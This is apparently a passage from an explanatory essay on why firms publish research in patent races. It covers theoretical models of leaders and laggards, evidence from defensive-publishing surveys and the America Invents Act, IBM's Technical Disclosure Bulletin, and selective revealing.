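- The laggard must convince the leader that it would really publish, when it might prefer to keep trying to win.
- The firms may disagree about how much the patent is worth or how much damage the article would do.
- Where several firms could benefit from a deal, each may leave the others to pay for it.
- A payment between competitors to protect a future monopoly may break antitrust law.

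A leader may also refuse to pay because a reputation for paying would attract new firms to the race. Firms could avoid some of these problems by agreeing to work together before the research begins. But Parchomovsky points out that a company can't form a joint venture with every potential rival, and that the rivals left out may form one of their own.

Lichtman and colleagues conclude that such deals are possible but unlikely, so they disagree with Parchomovsky more about the reasons than about the result. Neither article has data on how often firms negotiate over a threatened publication. Such deals would be hard to count because both sides have good reason to keep them secret.

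### What the public gains and loses

In the dice game, publication does not change how often someone invents the drug. When the firms are equal, at least one reaches eight increments in 43.75% of races. All of those races end in a monopoly without publication, but more than half end with two firms selling the drug when there is publication, so customers probably pay less.

Publication also lets the public learn about the research sooner. When Parchomovsky wrote, a patent application stayed secret until the patent office granted it, which took 18 months on average. Congress had already passed a law to make most applications public 18 months after filing, but a firm can publish an article before anyone has filed. Parchomovsky expected the benefits to be greatest in biotechnology, where many projects depend on the same basic results. He also expected large benefits in markets with network effects,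 where a product is worth more to each user as more people use compatible ones. A patent on a shared standard could force rivals to build incompatible products.

Publication brings these benefits but weakens the incentive to start research. Suppose that each of two equal firms had to spend $2.50 on a laboratory before its first roll. Without publication, both would enter the race, because each would expect to earn $2.875 from it. With publication, each would expect only $2.125 if both entered, so one would stay out. The chance that anyone invented the drug would then fall from 43.75% to the remaining firm's 25%.

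Publication can also lead to wasteful research. A trailing firm may keep researching only to block its rival, and Parchomovsky notes that some firms may enter a race for that purpose alone. Each firm must also spend money watching its competitors. The leader might work faster to file before anyone can block it, or invest less because the prize is less certain.

Lichtman and colleagues are no more certain about the overall effect. Contests that reward only the winner tend to attract too many competitors and may encourage them to take excessive risks. Letting the loser salvage something narrows the gap between winning and losing, but Lichtman and colleagues could not say whether this would help. Private deals would be worse for the public than either publication or an ordinary race. In the dice game, such deals would restore every monopoly that publication prevents, and the firms would still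 do the extra research.

Parchomovsky's lesson for courts was that a strict nonobviousness rule prevents patents on trivial inventions but also makes important inventions easier to block. If a patent in the equal-firm dice game required seven increments instead of six, a firm with only two could block a rival with eight. The chance of a patent would fall from 18.75% to 6.25%, even though the firms would be just as likely to make each discovery.

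## Why would the firm that is ahead publish?

Lichtman and colleagues concluded that the leader in a patent race would sometimes gain by publishing, though they doubted that a laggard often would. A paper can benefit the leader if it persuades the pursuers to quit, even if it also teaches them something they didn't know and counts as prior art against the leader's own patent application.

### Making the laggard give up

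Lichtman and colleagues give two examples, with figures that can be read as millions of dollars. In the first, a patent is worth 100 and each firm must spend 35 to stay in the race. The leader has a 60% chance of winning and the laggard 40%, so the leader can expect to earn 60 − 35 = 25 and the laggard 40 − 35 = 5. Both expect a profit, so both stay.

Then the leader publishes. The patent's expected value falls to 70, because the paper may make part of the invention obvious. The laggard's chance of winning rises to 45%, because it has learned from the paper. But its expected return is 45% of 70, or 31.5, which is less than the 35 it costs to continue. The laggard quits, and the leader spends 35 on a patent worth 70. The leader's payoff rises from 25 to 35.

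In the second example, the laggard has a 20% chance of winning but believes it has 60%, because it doesn't know how far the leader has got. The patent is again worth 100 and staying again costs 35, so the leader can expect 45. A paper from the leader corrects the laggard's mistake, but it also raises the laggard's true chance to 30% and cuts the value of the patent to 85. The laggard can now expect to win only 25.5 (30% of 85), which is less than the 35 it costs to stay, so it quits and the leader's payoff rises to 50.

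The strategy works only if the laggard is already close to quitting. If staying in the first race cost 30 instead of 35, the laggard would remain after the publication, and the leader's payoff would fall from 30 to 8.5.

Lichtman and colleagues also build a formal model, in which a leader whose paper would drive out the laggard gains by publishing if:

v + p₀βx > pₐx

Here x is the value of the patent if nobody publishes, and β is the share of that value that survives publication. The leader's chance of getting the patent is p₀ if it races alone, and pₐ if it stays silent and the laggard races on. The last term, v, is the profit from selling what nobody can patent after publication. If v is zero and a leader without rivals is sure to succeed, the condition becomes β > pₐ. In the first example, β is 70% and pₐ is 60%. In the second, they are 85% and 80%. A leader with a 95% chance of winning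 would then benefit from publishing only if it lost less than 5% of the patent's value, so the strategy suits a leader with a serious rival better than one that is far ahead.

A leader that only wants to correct a rival's mistake can earn more by showing the rival its technology in private than by publishing. In the second example, the patent would then keep its full value of 100. The laggard would still quit, because 30% of 100 is less than 35, and the leader would earn 65 instead of 50. Lichtman and colleagues think a leader would choose a public signal only if it did not know who its rivals were.

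A private deal is a poorer substitute for a publication that lowers the value of the patent. The firms would have to agree on how hard the laggard could work on a technology neither had finished, and the leader would have to check that the laggard complied.

Lichtman and colleagues see a better case for disclosure by leaders than by laggards. A laggard that learns how far behind it is can stop wasting money, and the leader usually goes on to file a patent application that describes the invention more fully. But a leader whose rivals have given up can slow down, so the invention may arrive later.

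### The leader's position under current law

Lichtman and colleagues suggested that lawmakers could encourage leaders to disclose by making a firm's early publications count less against its own patent than against its rivals' patents. American law now does this more than it did when they wrote. Inventors still have a year to file after publishing, but a rival can no longer stop the paper from counting against its patent by proving that it made the invention earlier.

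This change makes the leader's strategy more attractive. If the leader in the first example were sure to file within a year, the patent would still be worth 100 to it but only 70 to the laggard. The laggard would quit as before, and the leader would earn 65 instead of 35. The leader loses this advantage if the research takes more than a year to finish, or in Europe, where its own paper would normally count against its patent application.

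The law also affects another reason for a leader to publish. In what Parchomovsky called the "double preemption twist", the expected winner of a race publishes first to shield itself from a rival's publication. Lichtman and colleagues rejected this argument. They wrote that, under the law at the time, the leader's paper would not stop the laggard's paper from counting as prior art, and would only start the leader's own one-year deadline for filing a patent application.

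Their objection is weaker now, because a leader that publishes first and files for a patent within a year is safe from a laggard's later paper on the same invention, though not from any variations the laggard adds. But a leader that can already describe its invention fully could file immediately, which would protect it against the variations too.

### Making the race longer

Baker and Mezzetti (2005) argue in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* that a company may tell patent examiners about a piece of prior art even when it wants the patent itself, because each disclosure raises the quality that an invention needs to be patented and so prolongs the race. The usual explanation for these disclosures is that the company doesn't want a patent in that area and is making sure that nobody else gets one.

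A longer race gives trailing firms time to catch up, but it also costs more. In an earlier version of the work, Baker and colleagues explain that the extra cost can sometimes discourage trailing firms from competing hard, so a leader might want to prolong a race it is winning.

A coin-toss race like the one used for the laggard can show which firm gains, though the numbers are not Baker and Mezzetti's. A patent is worth $100 million. The leader needs two more steps to earn it, and the follower needs three. In each round, both firms pay for research, and a coin toss decides which of them takes its next step. Each firm must decide at the start whether to stay until the end.

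The leader can publish one step that both firms have already taken. Neither firm learns anything from this, but the leader now needs three steps to win and the follower needs four. The follower's chance of winning rises from 31.3% to 34.4%, and the race lasts 4.8 rounds on average instead of 3.1.

| | Leader stays silent | Leader publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Research costs each firm $1 million a round** | | |
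| Follower's average payoff | $28.1 million | $29.6 million |
| Leader's average payoff | $65.6 million | $60.8 million |
| **Research costs each firm $8 million a round** | | |
| Follower's average payoff | $6.3 million | $0 (it quits) |
| Leader's average payoff | $43.8 million | $52.0 million |

When research is cheap, the publication helps the follower and hurts the leader. When research is expensive, the follower quits, because it would lose about $4 million on average by staying in the race. The leader then no longer risks losing the patent. It still advances in only half of the rounds, so it needs six on average to finish alone. In this race, the leader would publish the shared step only if research were expensive, and the follower would want to publish it if research were cheap.

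A longer race also favours the firm that is better at research, because luck matters less. Bar finds that a strong firm may publish for this reason. Suppose one firm wins 60% of the rounds. If both firms need one more step, the stronger firm has a 60% chance of getting the patent. If a publication leaves both needing three steps, the stronger firm's chance rises to 68%.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, note that disclosures of the kind Baker and Mezzetti describe may harm society if they weaken the incentive to do research. In their own model, competition tends to shorten research instead, because a firm that fears losing the race patents its invention before developing it as far as it should. When they fitted the model to American seed breeding of the late 1980s, the best research time for society was 43% longer than the time firms took. They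 think the US switch to first-to-file in 2013 probably strengthened the fear of losing the race. A leader that can already get a patent may therefore prefer to end the race at once by patenting.

### Showing strength without giving too much away

A disclosure can discourage a rival even if it doesn't affect anyone's patent. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models a leader that has reached a halfway point in its research and must decide whether to pay for development. Its rival can't see that decision. If the leader discloses its results, the rival concludes that the leader is committed to the project, because disclosure has a small cost that a firm giving up would have no reason to pay.

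Gill offers Boeing as a possible example. In January 2003 the company announced a name for its planned 7E7 airliner, later the 787 Dreamliner, more than five years before it expected the aircraft to enter service. Boeing said in its press release that the name signalled its commitment to developing the aircraft. It may have been trying to discourage competitors, but it also had an obvious reason to address airlines planning their next orders.

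In Gill's model, disclosure lets a rival with worse results close part of the gap. If the leader's results score 0.8 out of 1, the rival's results score 0.4, and disclosure closes half the gap, the rival moves up to 0.6. Disclosure helps the rival more when the leader's results are better.

The leader's best choice therefore depends on how good its results are. Suppose development costs are moderate and two firms could both profit from selling competing products. A leader with poor results abandons the project. One with promising results discloses them, hoping the rival will quit. One with very good results keeps them secret, unless disclosure would leak very little.

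Whether the leader discloses also depends on development costs. When they are low and competition is not too strong, the rival will stay whatever the leader publishes, so the leader doesn't disclose. When they are high, a leader that invests may always disclose, because disclosure will certainly make the rival quit. When costs are moderate and competition is strong, the leader doesn't need to disclose, because the rival takes silence as a sign that the leader is investing.

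A leader can also reveal that it has succeeded without explaining how. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) examines companies that announce patent applications while the applications are still secret. In September 2015, for example, PyroGenesis Canada announced that it had filed a provisional application for a one-step process to make high-purity silicon.

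Such an announcement gives a rival a reason to give up, because the leader may soon have a patent that the rival could infringe. But it also shows that the problem has a solution, which encourages a rival working along similar lines. In Angenendt and Ganglmair's model, the leader therefore keeps quiet when the two firms' research is very similar, unless it has enough to gain from the announcement in the product market.

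Angenendt and Ganglmair's study of press releases by American firms fits this prediction. Firms announced more patent applications in industries where their research was less similar and where a company tends to hold back when it faces a stronger competitor. But the study estimates how similar firms' research is from how similar their products are, and two companies can sell similar products while doing different research. *Deterrent Disclosure*, by Glaeser and Landsman, also links patent disclosure to competition.

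### How much should a strong firm reveal?

*Patents, Invalidity, and the Strategic Transmission of Enabling Information* (Anton and Yao, 2003) considers a firm that has already invented a new product and knows its production cost. The firm's patent will keep a competitor out of the market unless a court finds the patent invalid. If that happens, the competitor can use whatever the firm has disclosed, but it will produce less if it believes the firm's costs are very low.

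In a simple example of the tradeoff (again with numbers that are not the model's), a court has struck down the leader's patent, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units the two firms sell. The leader can make a unit for $20. If it disclosed as little as it could in the patent, the follower can make one for $50.

| What the follower learns | Follower's cost per unit | Leader's profit |
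|---|---|---|
| Nothing more, and it assumes that the leader's cost is $40 | $50 | $1,111 |
| The leader's true cost, but no more about the method | $50 | $1,344 |
| The leader's true cost, through a partial disclosure | $45 | $1,225 |
| The whole method | $20 | $711 |

The leader gains $114 from the partial disclosure, because the follower's belief that it faces a strong competitor raises the leader's profit by more than the help to the follower reduces it. If the disclosure cut the follower's cost to $40, the leader would gain nothing.

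The follower can infer how capable a firm is from a partial disclosure because a firm can't reveal a better method than it has, and a weaker firm would lose too much by revealing as much as a stronger one. More capable firms therefore disclose more, but only less capable firms disclose everything they know.

A stronger patent does not necessarily lead a firm to disclose more. The signal and the leaked knowledge matter only if the patent fails, because a patent that holds keeps the competitor out of the market. A stronger patent is less likely to fail, which reduces both the expected gain and the expected loss from disclosing, so a firm with a strong patent may still withhold a great deal.

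*Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) reaches a related result for better ways of making an existing product. The competitor can copy what the firm discloses, but may have to pay damages. The firm patents a small improvement and discloses all of it, because copying would not be worth the risk. It patents a larger improvement but keeps part of it secret. The competitor copies the rest, and its expected damages work like a licence fee. If a court would find infringement 40% of the time and set a royalty of 10% of the price, the expected fee is 4% of the price. When legal protection is weak, the firm relies mainly on secrecy for its largest improvements.

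### Publishing around a patent, or instead of one

A leader that already has an invention may worry more about patents that others will obtain later than about losing the race. Poynder, a journalist, reports that IBM received an American patent on the scanning tunnelling microscope in 1982, and that by 1989 competitors had surrounded it with patents on small improvements, a tactic known as picket-fencing. Owners of such patents can demand favourable terms for using the original technology. Poynder quotes the argument that IBM could have prevented this by publishing the improvements first.

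Publication would have let competitors use those improvements too, but they would still have needed a licence for the microscope itself. IBM would also have had to think of each improvement first, so it probably could not have blocked every improvement patent.

Johnson (2014), in *Defensive publishing by a leading firm*, asks why a firm with a patentable invention might publish it instead of patenting it or keeping it secret. Publication teaches rivals about the invention and gives up the right to exclude them, but it stops them from patenting it, which they might do if the firm kept it secret. Publication should therefore be most attractive when rivals could easily design around the firm's patent but could do real damage with a patent of their own. Johnson's data suggest that defensive publishing has become more common, especially among firms that fear bad patents on software and business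 methods.

A firm may also want other companies to build on its invention. Bar-Gill and Parchomovsky (2003), in *The Value of Giving Away Secrets*, argue that a patent holder can earn more by claiming less and publishing the rest. A broad patent may deter companies that would otherwise improve the invention, because they fear the holder will demand too much once they have invested.

Suppose a company could spend $6 million on an improvement worth $10 million. If a broad patent let its holder demand $5 million afterwards, the company would lose $1 million, so it would never start and the holder would earn nothing. If a narrower patent let the holder demand only $3 million, the company would make $1 million and the holder $3 million. The holder of the broad patent can't get the same result just by promising to demand only $3 million, because once the improvement exists, it would earn more by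 breaking the promise.

A firm's commitment not to patent what it has published is less convincing under American law, because an inventor can publish something and still apply for a patent within a year. Bar-Gill and Parchomovsky propose changing the novelty rule to make the commitment more credible.

### Where the predictions conflict

The table below compares the conditions under which each model predicts publication. The alternatives for Baker and Mezzetti, Johnson, and Bar-Gill and Parchomovsky are inferences from how the mechanisms work.

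| Model | The leader discloses when | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtman and colleagues | The laggard will quit and the patent will keep most of its value | It stays silent, or shows rivals its work in private |
| Parchomovsky | It expects a rival to publish first | It files for a patent |
| Baker and Mezzetti | A longer race would cost its pursuers too much | It stays silent and tries to finish quickly |
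| Gill | Its results are promising and the rival might quit | It keeps very good results secret |
| Angenendt and Ganglmair | The rival's research is different enough that the news will not encourage it | It keeps its patent application quiet |
| Anton and Yao, new products | It wants to show that its costs are low | It withholds part of what it knows, even with a strong patent |
| Anton and Yao, better processes | The improvement is small | It combines a patent with secrecy, or relies mainly on secrecy if protection is weak |
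| Johnson | It cares more about blocking others' patents than about excluding rivals | It patents if exclusion is valuable, or keeps the invention secret if rivals are unlikely to patent it |
| Bar-Gill and Parchomovsky | It wants others to improve its invention and pay for licences | It claims a broad patent |

In Lichtman and colleagues' model of leaders, a paper is a sign of success because a firm publishes after completing the first stage of research, but in their model of laggards it is a sign of failure because a firm publishes after failing that stage. A rival that doesn't know which kind of firm it is facing can't tell whether to give up or press on. If laggards publish often, a leader will find it harder to deter rivals by publishing.

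The models also differ on what the strongest firms do. In Anton and Yao's model of new products, firms disclose more as they become more capable, while in Gill's model a leader with very good results may disclose nothing. This is partly because Gill's leader must reveal its exact result or stay silent, whereas Anton and Yao's firm can choose how much to reveal. A company that can release a result in pieces therefore has less reason to hide it completely.

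A leader's progress has opposite effects on the follower in two of the models. Lichtman and colleagues assume that both firms want the same patent, so the leader's progress is bad news for the follower. Angenendt and Ganglmair assume that the follower can develop its own version, so the leader's success may encourage it to try. A leader therefore needs to know whether the follower could still sell a product after losing the race for the patent.

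## Do companies in fact publish to block patents?

Many companies publish to stop others from patenting inventions they want to use themselves. Henkel and Pangerl (2008), in *Defensive Publishing*, interviewed 44 patent professionals at 37 mostly German companies and found that 26 of the companies published some inventions defensively. The share ranged from less than 1% to 35% of a company's inventions, with a median between 6% and 10%.

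The interviewees gave two main reasons for publishing. Some wanted to keep an invention free to use and didn't need to exclude anyone else. Others doubted that they could get a patent. Publishing makes most sense when the patent office might reject the company's application but later grant a rival the same patent. A company that is sure of getting a patent can apply for one, and if it is sure nobody could get one, it can safely keep the invention secret.

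The interviewees rarely connected any of this with patent races. Henkel and Pangerl asked 36 of them about the theory that a laggard publishes to hold back the leader. None knew of a case, and 26 dismissed the idea. Nineteen objected that a company seldom knows how far its competitor has got, and 13 said that either company could apply for a patent on its intermediate results. Germany already had a first-to-file rule, so the old American rule can't be the main reason for their scepticism. But the sample was small, and a patent manager may not know why a research team published a paper.

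### What changed after the America Invents Act

The largest statistical test supports the theory that the patent managers dismissed. Valentine and colleagues expected the American switch to first-to-file to lead companies to publish more in technologies where they were behind, because it gave them more time to block a rival. They compared 2008–2010 with 2013–2015 for 821 American public companies that had published at least one scientific paper, leaving out 2011 and 2012, when companies could already see the change coming.

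The study covers 462 of the technology classes that patent offices use to sort inventions. It counts a company as lagging in a class if that class makes up a smaller share of the company's patents than it does for about three quarters of the companies filing there. The company must also have filed in the class that year, which shows that it has not abandoned the technology. IBM lagged in aircraft, which made up 0.004% of its patents, compared with 9.4% of Boeing's. The average company patented in about 13.5 classes between 2008 and 2010 and lagged in about 4.5 of them.

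Valentine and colleagues then used difference-in-differences, a method that compares two changes. Suppose a company's papers related to its lagging classes rise from 40 a year to 45 after the law changes, while those related to its other classes rise from 40 to 44. The company would probably have published four of the five extra papers anyway, so the researchers would attribute only the fifth to the law, a rise of 2.5%.

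The actual estimate was also 2.5%, after allowing for changes that affected a whole company or a whole technology in a given year. It is unlikely to be a fluke, because publications in lagging and other classes had moved together before the law. Valentine and colleagues also shuffled which classes counted as lagging within each company 1,000 times, and the average effect was close to zero.

The median company, however, published four papers a year in all fields, so a 2.5% rise would mean about one more paper a decade. The average rise could be small even if a few companies responded strongly. The estimate also doesn't measure how much companies were publishing to block patents before the law changed, because a company that was already doing so and continued at the same rate would add nothing to it.

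These figures come from the April 2024 draft. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Valentine and colleagues repeat the finding about lagging classes but give no percentage, and they no longer mention financially constrained companies. In 2022, the study's main comparison was between constrained companies and others, rather than between lagging classes and others.

The draft also compares groups of companies and technologies that should have reacted more or less strongly if blocking was the motive.

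| Comparison | Rise where theory predicts a stronger reaction | Rise elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Company files few patents abroad | 9.0% | 2.2% |
| Company files few patents abroad first | 8.0% | 1.3%* |
| High debt relative to assets | 2.8% | 2.0%* |
| High debt relative to cash | 3.5% | 1.3%* |
| Inventors often change employers | 2.8% | 1.4%* |
| State law makes it easier to hire a rival's staff | 2.5% | 2.8%* |
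| Few experienced patent attorneys in the field | 2.8% | 1.1%* |
| Three companies hold a large share of the patents | 3.9% | 1.6%* |
| Many companies file patents in the field | 2.8% | 0.7%* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The first two rows are the best evidence that companies publish to block patents. Other countries already had first-to-file rules, so the Act mattered most to companies that relied on American patents, and those companies reacted most. The results for financial constraints are much weaker, because the gaps between constrained and other companies (0.8 and 2.2 percentage points) are well within the likely statistical error. The two groups may have behaved alike. The comparison of state laws doesn't support the theory, because the estimate is slightly higher where hiring a rival's staff is harder.

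Companies may also have published more in lagging classes because they had stopped trying to patent there. Valentine and colleagues find that patent filings fell in those classes. Part of that fall follows from the definition, since a class counted as lagging only if the company had recently filed in it, so every lagging class had filings to lose. But Chakravarty, in *The America Invents Act and Innovation by Small Entities*, also finds that patenting declined after the Act among both small and large organisations. A company that gives up on a patent no longer needs to keep the research quiet until it files, so its scientists are free to publish. Papers would then increase in lagging classes even if no company wanted to block a rival.

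### Did the papers cause rivals' rejections?

If the papers worked as blocks, examiners should have rejected more of the rivals' applications. Valentine and colleagues looked at rejected applications from other companies in the same classes. After the Act, the share rejected for lack of novelty rose by 1.2 percentage points more in lagging classes than elsewhere, and the share rejected for obviousness rose by 5.0 points more.

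These are shares of rejections, not of applications, so they can rise even when examiners find no more applications obvious than before. Suppose examiners reject 100 applications, 60 of them for obviousness. If they later reject only 90, still 60 of them for obviousness, the share rises from 60% to 67%.

This result could also arise if examiners became stricter in crowded classes for reasons unrelated to companies' publishing. About a quarter of the companies filing in any class count as lagging there, so the classes with the most companies also have the most laggards, and the laggards' papers would appear to be responsible. For their main result, Valentine and colleagues could rule out changes that affected a whole class in a given year. Here those changes were what they wanted to measure, so they adjusted only for the number of applications. The Act also expanded what counts as prior art,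 which gave examiners more grounds for rejection even where nobody published more.

The most direct evidence would be examiners citing the laggards' papers when rejecting the rivals' applications, but Valentine and colleagues did not check for this.

In *Corporate science in the patent system*, Della Malva and Hussinger (2012) studied how company papers affect semiconductor patent applications at the European Patent Office. In an earlier version, they report that company papers challenged the novelty and inventive step of applications significantly more than other prior art did. The papers mostly did so in combination with other documents, such as earlier patents.

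A company paper can therefore help to block a patent, at least in one industry and under European rules. A single paper is a less reliable way to block a particular rival, because its effect depends on what else the examiner finds. A company that also publishes research related to its own patents is better placed, since the patents and papers can count together against a rival's application. The study doesn't show whether the companies meant to block anyone.

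### IBM's Technical Disclosure Bulletin

IBM's motive is easier to identify because it published the *IBM Technical Disclosure Bulletin* specifically for patent examiners. *Open disclosure using invention pledges* (Bhaskarabhatla, Deng and Liu, 2024) describes IBM's programme of giving away patentable inventions as the largest of its kind in American history.

*Defensive Disclosure under Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings, 2012) counts IBM's disclosures in the Bulletin. In 1958, the Bulletin's first year, IBM disclosed 119 inventions and filed for patents on 378. By 1967 it was disclosing 1,143 a year and patenting 439. Disclosures peaked at 4,229 in 1990, when IBM patented about one in five of the inventions its researchers reported.

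Baker and colleagues cited IBM as evidence that companies disclose inventions to prolong patent races, a theory Baker and Mezzetti later developed. IBM's inventors both patented and disclosed. Clapper, one of the most productive, had 70 patents and 33 disclosures between 1958 and 1967. But Henkel and Pangerl point out that the IBM data, though consistent with the theory, don't show why the inventors published.

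Later patents that cite the Bulletin don't settle the matter either. Bhaskarabhatla, Liu and Deng (2019) examined patents from 1976 to 1998 and found that those citing IBM's disclosures were at least as good as those that did not. This suggests that IBM was not just giving away its worst ideas. But such a count includes only patents that the disclosures failed to stop, and misses any that they blocked completely.

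Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings reject the patent-race explanation and argue that IBM published because antitrust law had made its patents less valuable. The American government brought a second antitrust case against IBM in 1952, and the 1956 settlement required IBM to license all its existing and future patents to anyone who applied. IBM could no longer use a patent to keep competitors out, but a competitor's patent could still stop IBM from using its own invention. Publishing the invention prevented that at much lower cost than patenting it.

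In their model, a company runs a greater risk of antitrust action as it patents more of its inventions. Suppose an invention is worth $10 million with a working patent and $6 million if the company discloses it. If the authorities act, a patented invention is also worth only $6 million. Suppose the chance of action equals the share of inventions the company patents. A company that patents everything is then certain to face action and earns $6 million per invention, the same as if it had disclosed everything. It does best by patenting half, which earns an average of $7 million per invention. If action also brings a penalty of $4 million for each patented invention, the best share falls to a quarter.

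Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings tested this using the third American case against IBM, which ran from 1969 to 1982. After adjusting for employee numbers and research spending, they found that IBM made about 566 more disclosures a year during the case than before it. The share of its inventions that it disclosed was 19 percentage points higher.

This test has only 25 yearly observations and no other company for comparison, so anything else that changed at IBM around 1969 could explain the result. The disclosed share had already risen from 24% in 1958 to 72% in 1967, before the third case began. The 1956 settlement could explain that earlier rise, but so could researchers learning to use a new programme.

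IBM's researchers had their own reasons to publish in the Bulletin. The company gave them three points toward career awards for a patent, one for a disclosure and none for a scientific paper. Former research directors told Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings that researchers seemed to prefer disclosures because patents took much longer. The point system may help explain why disclosures kept rising after the American case ended in 1982, although a European case was also under way.

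*An Organizational Perspective on Patenting and Open Innovation* links IBM's return to patenting to management changes in 1989, when the company had a new head of research and faltering finances. IBM had reached a five-year understanding with the European Commission in 1984, so legal pressure was easing at about the same time. The dates alone don't show which mattered more. The change was profitable, as IBM's income from patent licences rose from $30 million in 1992 to $1.5 billion in 2000.

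Xerox is a better test of the antitrust explanation. In 1975 it settled an American antitrust case by agreeing to license its patents to competitors for little or nothing, and the next year it began its own disclosure programme, with 456 disclosures and 460 patents. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings (2014), in *Defensive Disclosure of Patentable Inventions under Antitrust Enforcement*, used a difference-in-differences comparison and found that Xerox became less likely to patent inventions in the classes affected by the settlement. A company-wide change would not explain a fall in those classes alone.

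Even if the antitrust explanation is right, IBM was still publishing to block patents. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings agree with Baker and Mezzetti that IBM's disclosures could stop others from getting patents, but the two pairs disagree about what IBM gained. If IBM was trying to win patent races, similar companies today have the same reason to publish, but if it was coping with antitrust settlements, few companies have ever been in its position.

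### Drug markets, investors and recruits

Competition can lead a company to publish even when no patent is at stake. In *Getting Competition Down to a Science*, Polidoro and Theeke (2012) argue that competition from similar drugs affects how much a drug company publishes in leading medical journals, because articles help regulators and doctors assess its drug. When articles about a competing drug appear, the company also has reason to publish evidence that its own drug is different.

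A company has usually patented a drug long before it publishes this kind of article, so the article is unlikely to be an attempt to block a rival's patent on the same drug. Valentine and colleagues found a larger effect in technologies with more competitors and took this as a sign of blocking, but companies might also publish more when they are competing for customers.

Investors are another possible audience. Baruffaldi, Simeth and Wehrheim link scientific papers to investors' demand for information in *Asymmetric Information and R&D Disclosure*. Some companies published more after losing their stock analysts, which supports the idea. Dang, Motohashi and Zhao studied drug inventions that companies had both patented and described in a scientific paper in *Patent Information Disclosure and Market Reactions* (2025). Share prices already reacted substantially when the paper came out. Investors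 evidently learn from companies' papers, but that doesn't show that companies published them for investors.

Investor demand is a poor explanation for what happened after the America Invents Act. Valentine and colleagues' method removes any increase that affects all of a company's papers in a given year, so investor demand could explain the result only if investors had become more interested specifically in the technologies where the company was behind. Huang, Li, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of the Leahy-Smith America Invents Act on Firms' R&D Disclosure*, also found that companies that depended heavily on innovation cut back the written discussion of research in their annual reports more than other companies did. A company trying to inform investors would be more likely to expand that discussion.

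Recruitment has a similar weakness as an explanation for the rise after the Act, because a policy of letting scientists publish would normally apply to the whole company. A company might still hire new scientists to catch up in the classes where it was behind, and let them publish. Valentine and colleagues' data don't rule this out, but the fall in patenting in those classes makes it less likely.

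Recruitment probably explains the *IBM Journal of R&D*, founded in 1957, better than it explains the Bulletin. IBM was hiring scientists quickly, going from 11 physicists in 1956 to 328 in 1960. Corporate journals helped attract people with doctorates by making a company's laboratory feel more like a university. But from 1985 IBM left inventors' names out of the Bulletin, and an anonymous disclosure does little for a scientist's reputation, though it blocks a patent as well as a signed one.

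### Why publication counts reveal little about motive

Much of what companies publish to block patents appears outside scientific papers. Valentine and colleagues counted only journal articles and conference papers, so their count leaves out bulletins like IBM's. In Henkel and Pangerl's sample, 11 of the 37 companies sometimes filed a national patent application just to create prior art, for a fee as low as €50. Two companies posted inventions on a notice board at the factory gate and had a notary confirm the date. One interviewee suggested publishing in a small Danish magazine for farmers, where competitors would be unlikely to look.

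The same count also includes many papers that were not meant to block patents. Henkel and Pangerl found that companies used ordinary articles, talks and trade-fair displays defensively, but that these were almost impossible to tell apart from publications with other purposes.

Matching papers to patents is also imprecise. Valentine and colleagues linked their 462 patent classes to only 120 scientific fields, based on which fields the patents in each class cited most. One paper can therefore count towards several classes, including some where the company lags and some where it does not. This probably makes a real difference between the two kinds of class harder to detect. An extra paper in the right field may also have little to do with anything a rival was trying to patent.

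Companies' own records would be better evidence. At IBM, committees of technical and legal staff reviewed each invention and decided whether to patent it, disclose it or do nothing. Homer Sarasohn, a former IBM executive, wrote in 1973 that managers should decide at the start of each major project what researchers could publish and what they should withhold. Records of those decisions could show whether a company had a particular rival in mind, wanted to keep an invention free to use, or was simply letting its scientists publish.

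## Can a company's publications steer what others research?

A publication can change what other people work on even when no patent is involved. A company may want rivals to leave a line of research so that it has the field to itself, or it may want outsiders to solve problems that hold up its own products. A battery maker with a promising new electrolyte might want competing manufacturers to look elsewhere and university chemists to find out why the electrolyte degrades.

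One paper can have both effects because its readers want different things. A competing manufacturer learns that someone else is ahead, while a university chemist, who doesn't sell batteries, gains an interesting new material to study.

Publishing to push rivals away from a research area resembles what the leader in a patent race does when it publishes to make a laggard quit. The race models have no equivalent of publishing to draw outsiders in, because everyone in them wants the same prize.

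### Revealing some things and keeping others

Selective revealing means disclosing some knowledge to influence what others do, while keeping the rest secret. In *Cui Bono?*, Alexy, George and Salter (2013) developed a theory of when this helps a company. In their definition, the disclosure is voluntary and irrevocable, the company could have kept the knowledge to itself, and even its competitors can use what it reveals.

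A company that wants help with its research normally signs a contract with a partner. Alexy and colleagues argue that revealing information publicly may work better when the company doesn't know who could help, when negotiating with many partners would cost too much, or when the obvious partner refuses. Hewlett-Packard and Intel, for example, have published calls for research that describe problems they face. Such a call brings in free proposals that show how far the research has got and which approaches exist. The company can then fund or hire the people with the best ideas.

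A company can reveal either a problem or a solution, and it can do so to extend an existing technology or to create a new one. Alexy and colleagues name the four combinations:

| | To extend an existing technology | To create a new technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Reveal a problem** | Issue-spreading: describe a current difficulty and invite solutions | Agenda-shaping: publicise the questions that matter for the technology the company prefers |
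| **Reveal a solution** | Product-enhancing: release part of a product so that others improve it | Niche-creating: share a new method so that others accept it and a market forms around it |

Competitors sometimes reveal problems together. In the GreenTouch initiative, leading information technology companies set out what it would take to make networks 1,000 times more energy-efficient. This also showed suppliers and researchers where there would be demand for their work.

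The company may benefit even if nobody replies to it. People who use what it has revealed tend to work on its problems, so their results are more relevant to it. They also pick up its vocabulary and its way of dividing up the subject, so their results are easier for it to absorb. Alexy and colleagues call this induced isomorphism, meaning that the company gets others to produce knowledge more as it does. They describe it as a subtle use of power and expect some of the people affected not to notice.

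A company's publications can lead university scientists to do follow-on work on its problems, which is called collateral research. The company still has to get hold of what the scientists learn, and Hicks argued that its own papers help it trade for that knowledge.

The engineering firm Arup developed a way to use lifts safely during a fire, when the established rule was to avoid them. It revealed its solution to competitors and to the regulators of new buildings, because it couldn't sell the solution until enough of them accepted it. According to Alexy and colleagues, this created a new field, fire engineering, with Arup as its main authority. Arup kept its technical lead by choosing carefully what to reveal.

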